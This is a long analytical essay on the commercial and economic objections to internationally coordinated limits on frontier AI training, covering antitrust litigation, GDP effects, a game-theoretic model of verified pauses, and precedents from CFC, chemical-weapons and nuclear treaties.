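The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They say slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements of support are much weaker evidence than a signed contract, but a successful antitrust plaintiff can collect three times the damages, so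 company lawyers have reason to be careful. Felstead had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even plainly beneficial cooperation.

### How a government could permit a joint pause

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem that a private agreement faces by capping training compute for every frontier developer, because firms that obey a law aren't conspiring with their competitors. This would be true with or without a treaty.

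Congress could also leave the decision to the firms and exempt their agreement from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research, but only partially, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

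Regulators did not welcome the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established firms from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was a little softer and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes options that don't require Congress. The agencies could publish guidance, or a company could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue.

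Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption. Guidance is quicker and easier to change, but it binds only the agencies, so subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. Guidance also works better for sharing information about a security flaw than for agreeing when to train the next model, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

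Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety. That is true of evaluators and security repairs, which a company can arrange alone, but it doesn't help with a pause that makes commercial sense only if rivals join it.

### Does a slowdown suit the leaders?

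Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would help their finances. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) explains that these companies have to pay for successive research cycles while also building the capacity to serve more customers, and that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and described the request for an exemption as a pretext for a cartel.

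Some critics also suspect that safety rules would shut out smaller competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic can afford independent testing and complicated legal requirements but a ten-person start-up can't. Rules that apply only to frontier developers would avoid much of this problem, although Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that they would still let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers.

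There is some basis for suspecting that the appeals were financially motivated, because a joint halt would probably improve OpenAI's results and might improve Anthropic's. But Hsiao adds that no public evidence shows cost pressure prompted them. The newsletter writer Alberto mentions a reading of Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before the share sale, and replies that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose anything. Alberto doesn't think a company's need to satisfy investors rules out other motives.

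Anthropic's delay also fits badly with a purely financial motive. A firm that holds back alone loses money in both versions of the two-firm model, so a company interested only in profit would campaign for a joint halt and keep training until it got one. Because the delay is short and a reputation for caution may attract recruits and customers, it is weak evidence of sincerity.

If critics are right that the leading firms would save money by limiting training together, a compute cap would cost those firms little, and the commercial objection to it is weaker. The losses would fall mainly on customers, shareholders who had paid for growth, and suppliers such as chipmakers.

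### Money for political campaigns

Even if a limit would raise the firms' profits, some of them and many of their investors oppose it, and they have a lot of money to spend. Leading the Future, a network of campaign committees that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. These sums came early in the campaign for the November 2026 elections, so the total is probably higher.

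The amounts are large for a political campaign but tiny for the AI industry. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $100 million about every eight hours. No company earned anything comparable from peaceful nuclear explosions, so no industry could pay for a campaign of this size against the test bans.

Companies can influence policy without giving money to campaigns. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the American government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia has since sought out lobbyists with ties to the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November.

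The elections also showed the limits of spending. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and many winners had promised to act on these issues. In the House, Lori Trahan was reworking a bill that would require companies to disclose and audit the use of AI systems to build new models, but would not order anyone to stop training.

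## What would a limit on training cost a state?

A joint halt to training might leave the leading AI firms richer but still harm the countries they work in. Spending on data centres could fall. The public would wait longer for the growth and medical treatments that better models might bring, and a government could lose ground to a rival. Economists have measured the investment fairly well, but nobody has good figures for the other two losses, which are probably larger.

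### Lost investment

Spending on American data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) puts this at about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year.

Much less of this spending counts towards American growth, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. To calculate GDP, statisticians count a company's spending on equipment as investment and then subtract whatever it imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million of imports, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $25 million. The subtraction removes foreign production from the total and doesn't mean that the imports made the country poorer.

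Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending since mid-2024 went on imports, with a share of nearly 90% for computers and about 10% for construction. He put the numbers into FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model of the American economy. In the model, the data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Share prices had also risen along with the building, and shareholders spend more when they are richer. Together the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6%, or roughly $190 billion a year, and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

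Published estimates of AI's share of American growth range from almost nothing to almost all of it, and differences in how they treat imports explain much of the range. Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That figure includes spending on imported equipment, whereas growth measures only domestic production. Furman also warned against concluding that growth would have been close to zero without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

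Federal Reserve economists have since subtracted the imports quarter by quarter. In the last three months of 2025, AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth before the subtraction and 0.14 points after it. In the next quarter it contributed 0.73 points after the subtraction, about a third of the 2.1% total growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution varies because companies import far more computers in some quarters than in others.

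Wells Fargo attributes about a quarter of the past year's GDP growth to AI spending after allowing for imports, according to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A* (2026). The forecasting firm Capital Economics says AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and expects about the same for 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*.

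Estimates that include shareholders' extra spending are higher. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* puts the combined effect at more than a percentage point of growth. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes 1.3 points to investment alone, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His figure is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's numbers unless it includes imported equipment.

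CBS News reported that Federal Reserve researchers had put AI-related spending at roughly 20% of GDP over the preceding year, which can't be right. That would be about $6 trillion, yet the same article puts the big technology companies' 2026 spending at around $800 billion. Even the Brookings projection in Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* is only 3.6% of GDP a year. CBS's source is probably *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July note by three Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) that covers data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, much as CBS describes. The note measures contributions to GDP growth, not shares of GDP, and contains no 20% figure. CBS may have meant a fifth of growth, which would be close to the Wells Fargo estimate.

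### Would an AI slump cause a recession?

Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued in November 2026 that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession". He leans towards thinking the recession would be worse than the slump after the 1990s technology boom, and he expects unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession is short. He bases this on earlier bubbles, after which economies recovered slowly. He is much less sure that AI is a bubble, calling himself "surprisingly uncertain" about it in *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026).

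Furman expects far less damage. In his simulation, ending the building boom and erasing the gains in AI shares would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession". Stephen Brown, chief North America economist at Capital Economics, estimates that shareholders' spending is adding about 0.5% to growth this year. He thinks a 20% fall in the S&P 500 share index would turn that into a 0.5% drag, for a total hit of 1%. He describes the result as a sharp slowdown rather than a recession.

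The economists assume crashes of different sizes. Krugman estimates that American shares could lose about $25 trillion if their total value returned to its 2019 level relative to GDP, according to Fraza's *Пол Кругман попередив про ризик рецесії у США через ІІ-бульбашку*, a Ukrainian news report. That loss would be more than 20% of their value, because 20% would imply that American shares are worth $125 trillion, about four times GDP, and they are worth far less. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how far shares would drop, so a milder forecast that assumes a smaller fall doesn't show that Krugman is wrong.

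Debt is harder to judge. Jared Bernstein, the third economist in that conversation, put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion a year and the revenue needed to justify its planned spending at $2 trillion to $3 trillion. He worried that opaque borrowing could make a bust worse, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* explains how this could happen. Private credit funds, which get most of their money from pension funds, insurers and university endowments, have lent heavily to data-centre builders. Banks also lend to the credit funds. If demand fell short and the builders defaulted, the losses would spread well beyond people who had chosen to buy AI shares.

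The strongest argument that a slump would be mild concerns construction. Builders have reason to finish the data centres they have started, and foreign suppliers would bear most of the loss in hardware orders. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics puts the direct loss to American growth at about 0.3 percentage points and expects Taiwan and Korea to suffer more, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Other American industries might recover a little. Spending on non-residential construction apart from data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year, and Furman notes that demand from AI holds back other building by raising interest rates.

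All these forecasts are about an investment slump, which a limit on training might not cause. Data centres also run existing models for customers, and demand for that would continue. But if a limit freed many of the chips now used for training and research, AI companies could serve more customers for some time without buying more chips. Share prices might fall before construction slows, because investors bought shares expecting models that don't exist yet.

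Some of the loss might also happen without a limit. Krugman notes that shares in the largest data-centre companies had already fallen 27% from their peak by early November, when no government was restricting training. A pause on building data centres, which the governor-elect of Texas wanted in her state, would cut investment more directly than a compute cap. If a cap reduced orders for chips, Taiwan and Korea would bear much of the cost of an agreement between the United States and China, so both would have reason to oppose it.

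### Forgone growth and medical progress

If training were frozen, a state could still get a lot more value from existing models. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing fast but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. They think AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly has older causes.

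The share of firms telling the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. That figure overstates how far AI has changed American business, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of respondents said AI had any effect on their company's operating earnings, a share no higher than before.

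AI has gone further in programming than in most work, but even there much of the gain is lost before it reaches the public. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Soto and colleagues explain such gaps by the fact that making one task faster helps a firm only as much as the rest of the process allows. If writing code takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes only 10% less time, because the firm still has to work out what customers want, test the software and sell it.

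Firms can remove some of these obstacles without a better model by reorganising work and connecting AI to their own systems. That costs money and takes time, and earlier general-purpose technologies raised productivity years after firms invested in them. If AI follows the same pattern, a country that stopped training today would keep gaining from existing models for years.

The argument that the largest gains need better models is still strong. In a lot of work, a mistake in any one of many steps spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job without error about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A fairly small improvement in the model can therefore turn a tool that needs constant checking into one that does the job, and reorganising the office can't fully make up for an unreliable model. The length of software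 task that models can complete has been doubling every several months, and Soto and colleagues calculate that at this pace models could handle a full week's work within years. A freeze would probably stop most of that progress.

Research may depend on frontier models even more than office work does. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that AI already speeds up research. OpenAI obtained that result with an unreleased model, so scientists could not have got it from the models on sale. Carollo and colleagues also cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold is a specialised system and not a frontier model in the sense used here, so it is less clear that medicine needs the largest training runs.

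There is no reliable estimate of how much a limit on training would set back medicine. New drugs must go through human trials, which take years no matter how good the model that suggested the drug was. A freeze would delay treatments rather than cancel them, but patients who died during the delay would not benefit.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has offered to accept these costs. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with another meeting due by November. The two countries would also have a channel for handling serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. China's statement called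 the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them, EconoTimes reports. Neither his account nor the White House announcement included a promise to slow down. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, and four days after the summit announcement he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press.

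Public statements are imperfect evidence of what a government would accept in private, because a leader who hoped to get something in return for restraint would be foolish to offer it for nothing. But they suggest that the US government, at least, values its lead highly.

### How long could two rivals hold back?

If only the leading country stops training, it can lose its lead. The Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. In this model, a leader that pauses alone for more than a year falls behind.

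If both countries stop developing more capable models, the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that they continue their safety research, so the danger falls while they wait. Each country is better off than in a race, but it would do better still by advancing in secret while the other one keeps its word. Gan gives the outcomes these values for each country:

- Both pause: 2.5.
- Both race: 1.0.
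- One advances secretly and gets away with it: 3.2 for that country and 0.6 for the one that waited.

In the payoffs, survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what happens afterwards is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally (2 each) unless one breaks away. During a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the delay reduces the payoff by 0.2, so pausing is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. In a race, the chance of catastrophe is 40% and development reduces the payoff by 0.8, so racing is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

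Inspections can make cheating a worse choice than cooperating. If inspectors catch a country in time, its rival resumes training and both are racing again, which is worth 1.0 to each. Compared with racing, honest cooperation gains a country 1.5 and successful cheating gains it 2.2. Cheating is therefore worse than cooperating once the chance of getting caught in time exceeds about 32%, because a 68% chance of gaining 2.2 is worth about 1.5.

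Inspections also cost money. In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so a pause is supportable only when the inspections needed to deter cheating cost each country no more than that.

The cost of deterrence rises during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power and overtakes the rival's frozen models sooner, so inspectors have less time to find the programme and must look harder.

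| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up in secret | Cost to each country of deterring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost, calculated from Gan's figures, reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower would need just under seven months to catch up. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

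An agreement lasts longer if it also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verify that it does. Gan's simulation suggests that matching would cut the danger under a 36-month pause by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% chance of catastrophe, lowering it to 6.8%, which makes pausing worth about 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and both countries will pay more for inspections, so the pause is supportable until month 25.5.

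In this model, forgone growth and medical progress would fall under the 0.2 that each country loses through delay. Gan chose that number for illustration and did not estimate what a country would really give up. The result is very sensitive to it. If the loss were 0.3 and nothing else changed, the pause would be supportable only until about month 12. Above roughly 0.44, the countries could not support a pause even at the start. Survival is worth 1 in the model, so a government that expected better AI models to make its citizens much richer could easily put the loss above 0.44. This strengthens the commercial objection, because the value a country gives up by pausing directly reduces what it will sacrifice to enforce the pause.

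Other inputs matter just as much. Halving the price of inspections keeps the pause supportable until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the two could not support a pause at Gan's basic price. American limits on China's access to chips might therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, though they could also affect China's willingness to sign one.

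The chances of catastrophe in the example are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With the simulated risks, a pause is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, the leader would consider a race too dangerous to restart even after catching its rival cheating, so the threat of restarting does not deter cheating. When Gan makes AI development much less dangerous, the pause is supportable only for the first few days at the basic inspection price, because the countries gain too little from cooperating. The 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The example is more useful for showing that a pause is shorter when the technology is more valuable and longer when inspections are cheaper.

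### Weighing the cost against the danger

The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares lost income with a risk to life by using the value that American agencies place on preventing one death. They use around $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This means, for instance, that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a risk expected to kill one of them, not that a particular person's life has that price. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per American, about $91,000.

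On this scale, the lost investment is small. If a limit on training ended the whole AI boom and cost 0.6% of GDP, each American would lose about $550 a year. The limit would be worth that loss if it reduced each person's chance of dying that year by one in 18,000.

Forgone growth could cost far more. The researchers who proposed a stop in October 2026 had perhaps ten years in mind. Suppose that better models would have added one percentage point to growth in each of those years. The lost income would add up to about $52,000 a person over the decade, so the stop would have to reduce the chance of death by about half a percentage point to be worth it. If better models would have added three points a year, the loss would be about $165,000 and the necessary reduction about 1.7 points. (Both sums ignore other growth and any lost income after the freeze ends, which would raise the cost, and neither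 discounts later years, which would lower it.)

The $10 million figure may be too high for large risks. Economists mostly estimate such values from small risks, for example from the extra pay that workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. Applying the figure to a 1% risk means assuming that people will pay a hundred times as much to avoid a hundred times the danger, and many households don't have the $100,000 this would require. But the calculation also includes only people alive today. Human extinction would prevent all later generations from being born, and anyone who cares about them should be willing to pay more to avoid it.

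People in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, so China might place a lower dollar value on avoiding the same risk than the United States does. This doesn't necessarily make a pause less attractive to China, because China would also give up less income per person.

Medical progress raises a more serious problem, because delaying it could also lead to deaths. Just under 1% of Americans die each year. If better models would have led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would raise the average person's chance of dying by about 0.09 percentage points, a loss worth about $9,000 at Jones's rate. The loss from ten years of delay would nearly equal that from a 1% risk of catastrophe. This estimate is probably too high, since most people who die are old and have fewer years to lose, and new treatments would not all arrive in the first year. Still,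 a government that expected AI to cure major diseases soon would have a much better reason to continue training than one that only wanted more output.

The danger itself is the least certain input. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so estimates come from judgement and from models like Gan's rather than from a past rate. A government also needs to know how much of the danger a limit would remove. In Gan's simulation, a two-year joint pause reduces the chance of global catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish developing advanced AI makes everyone safe. If the follower's later development remains dangerous, the same pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%.

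Even the smaller of these reductions would justify almost any economic loss, so people who accept such numbers find the commercial objection weak. But a government that puts the total risk at one in 10,000 would pay at most $1,000 a person to remove it, and the lost investment alone would reach that amount in about two years.

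## Have states limited other technologies that made money?

No test ban forced a government to close a profitable civilian business, but other agreements have restricted chemicals and nuclear technology that companies sold at a profit. High commercial value therefore doesn't make a limit impossible. But the agreements differ a lot in how much the companies had to give up.

### Ending the trade in CFCs

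Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, cleaned electronic circuits and expanded insulating foam. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace how the American company DuPont, the largest producer, came to support a ban. They value the CFC business at about $1 billion a year. In 1975, a DuPont spokesman said related industries contributed over $8 billion a year to the American economy.

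In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. American consumer companies and then regulators turned against CFC aerosols, while European governments still allowed them. As a result, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 brought the competing producers under one agreement, and governments tightened its timetable as the evidence of damage grew:

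- In 1987 they agreed to halve production by 2000.
- In June 1990, in London, they agreed to end production by 2000.
- The United States later moved its own deadline forward to the end of 1995.
- Developing countries had until January 2010, with help from a fund that richer countries paid for.

The Protocol also allows exemptions for essential uses. A government can ask the other members to let production continue for a use that is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, if no feasible alternative exists. Asthma inhalers were the best-known case. A separate allowance covers CFCs that help make other products, and DuPont still uses its remaining stock to make one product.

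The limit has held very well. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Protocol with halting 99% of world production of these chemicals. The best-known breach came in the 2010s, when atmospheric scientists traced new emissions of one CFC largely to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the scientists published their findings.

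### Did DuPont change its mind because it had substitutes?

DuPont's scientists had identified possible replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company then stopped funding the research because customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs remained legal. This history doesn't quite fit a claim often made by people who doubt that the Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent, which is that DuPont supported it only because it already had replacements to sell.

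British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next summer, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. In March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The company still had substitutes for only some uses, and it warned that architects might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

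DuPont changed its position before most of the substitutes for CFCs were finished, but it could already see how they might make money. A ban would create a market for them that didn't otherwise exist. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few rivals could afford the research and factories needed to make them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's profits, and their price had not risen in real terms for over a decade.

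DuPont gave a different explanation. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas says the company followed the best available science, and another DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect already decided in 1986. Smith (1998) finds that DuPont explained itself differently to different audiences, which makes its strategy hard to determine. I don't think DuPont's motive matters much here, because the science and the profits favored the same decision.

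The CFC ban made DuPont less money than it had hoped. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuits altogether, and Congress taxed the windfall profits from the remaining CFCs. Still, DuPont had substitutes to sell, and it could have survived without either CFCs or the substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have no more expensive product ready to replace frontier models, and nearly all their revenue comes from AI models.

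### Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to a much bigger industry. American chemical companies exported $60 billion of goods a year, according to a letter from their trade association in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. The treaty allowed nearly all of this trade to continue. It bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon, and sorts chemicals into lists that determine how closely inspectors monitor the factories.

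| List | Examples | What a government must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Nearly all production (a country may hold at most one tonne, for research, medicine or protection) |
| Schedule 2 | Amiton (a pesticide), some nerve-agent ingredients | Plants that handle more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
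| Other organic chemicals | Much of the ordinary industry | Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Governments report each year's activity within 90 days after the year ends, and their plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year they cover, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit a sample of plants. The OPCW planned 200 of these inspections for 2025.

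Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. Three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council can block a request, and the host can restrict what inspectors see in order to protect trade secrets.

American chemical producers had practical reasons to support the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* records a Senate hearing in April 1997 at which Fred Webber, the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said that its members had helped draft the inspection rules. A company could negotiate what inspectors would see on routine visits, and an inspector who leaked its secrets would be personally liable.

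American companies would also have lost business if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty restricts members' trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Webber's association first said this put $600 million of exports at risk, but at the hearing he corrected the figure to $500 million to $600 million of imports and exports combined. Even the original figure was only about 1% of the industry's exports, so the trade restrictions help explain the industry's support for the treaty but probably weren't the whole reason. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, written by opponents of the treaty, suggested that the industry hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran.

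Some smaller companies objected. Dixie Chemical made neither weapons nor any of the chemicals on the three schedules, but it expected an inspection to cost up to $50,000 and reveal the temperatures, catalysts and methods that kept it in business. Makers of bulk chemicals had less to fear, because anyone could buy a licence for their methods.

Kathleen Bailey of the Livermore laboratory warned that inspections could expose military secrets too. In a trial, analysts had identified some ingredients of classified fuels in soil and water from outside rocket-fuel buildings, although they used several methods that treaty inspectors wouldn't need.

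The civilian industry continued, and the treaty has worked fairly well. Its worst failure is Syria, which joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. According to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), at least two sites the OPCW visited there in 2025 may be ones Syria should have declared.

The treaty was commercially cheap because no company made its living by selling nerve gas. Producers accepted paperwork and visitors, and kept their products.

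### Nuclear power and the inspectors

Nuclear power is a better test of the commercial objection than nuclear explosions are. Reactors supply about 9% of the world's electricity, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets its members build them. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian plants. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, along with a promise of access to it. (The treaty's separate promise about peaceful explosions came to nothing.)

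Inspection was essential because satellites can find a nuclear plant but can't show what happens inside it. It was also tolerable. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes how West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They weren't similarly worried about the rest of the country's defences, which inspectors wouldn't see at a power station. Inspection also helped West Germany by showing Moscow that it wasn't secretly building a bomb.

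The weak point is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that fissions easily. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To make reactor fuel that is 4.5% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 845 of the other atoms. To reach 90%, which is suitable for a bomb, it has to remove only about 148 more. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, and it can use the same machines to do the rest.

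The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid uranium enrichment. It relies on inspectors to notice if a country diverts uranium to weapons, and on other governments to react before it has a bomb. Iran enriched uranium to 60% while a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Some thirty countries run power reactors, and only seven of them have nuclear weapons. Governments have restricted the military use of a valuable technology for more than half a century while still using it to generate electricity. This was easier because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Klyman and Piliero compare AI training to enrichment, but they see no comparable boundary between a helpful model and a dangerous one.

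### When inspection reveals too little or too much

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so Vaynman and Volpe ask why governments manage to limit some of these technologies and not others. They start from a problem in all arms control, which is that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning the host's other secrets. Two features of a technology determine how hard this is.

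One factor is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to come closer because they can't learn enough from a distance.

The other is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Inspectors in a nuclear plant learn mostly about nuclear plants, but inspectors of a technology that every army unit and factory relies on may learn far too much. If a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, it falls into what they call the "dead zone", where nearly every form of inspection is either too weak to trust or too revealing to accept.

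A technology can move between these categories. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze long-range missiles, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators could tell them apart from a distance, so they stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

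Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. As civilian spacecraft gained the ability to dock with other craft, they also became able to sabotage them. The Soviets even wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies. These are their judgements on the ones most relevant here:

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | How widespread | Result |
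|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No | Narrow in both the military and the economy | Ban on new weapon states, with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | No | Narrow in the military, wide in the economy | Ban with intrusive inspections |
| Biological (since 1953) | No | Narrow in the military, wide in the economy | Ban without inspections |
| Cyber weapons | No | Wide in both | No agreement |
| AI (a forecast) | No | Wide in both | No workable agreement expected |

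The data don't include CFCs, because CFCs aren't weapons. If we stretched the theory to cover them, they would count as widespread but easy to identify, since a chemist can tell a CFC from its replacement. The Protocol relies on production and trade figures that governments report, and nobody has to work out whether a buyer wants the gas for a weapon.

The theory fits most of the history, but it doesn't explain the difference between chemical and biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe give the two the same ratings, yet they put only biological weapons in the dead zone, and only the chemical treaty got inspectors. A plausible explanation is that the chemical industry helped write the rules. Wide commercial use therefore makes inspection harder but doesn't rule it out.

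### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike from the outside, with any differences hidden in their code. They also expect AI to spread through so many weapons and products that no government would let a rival read the code. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they possess, but concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

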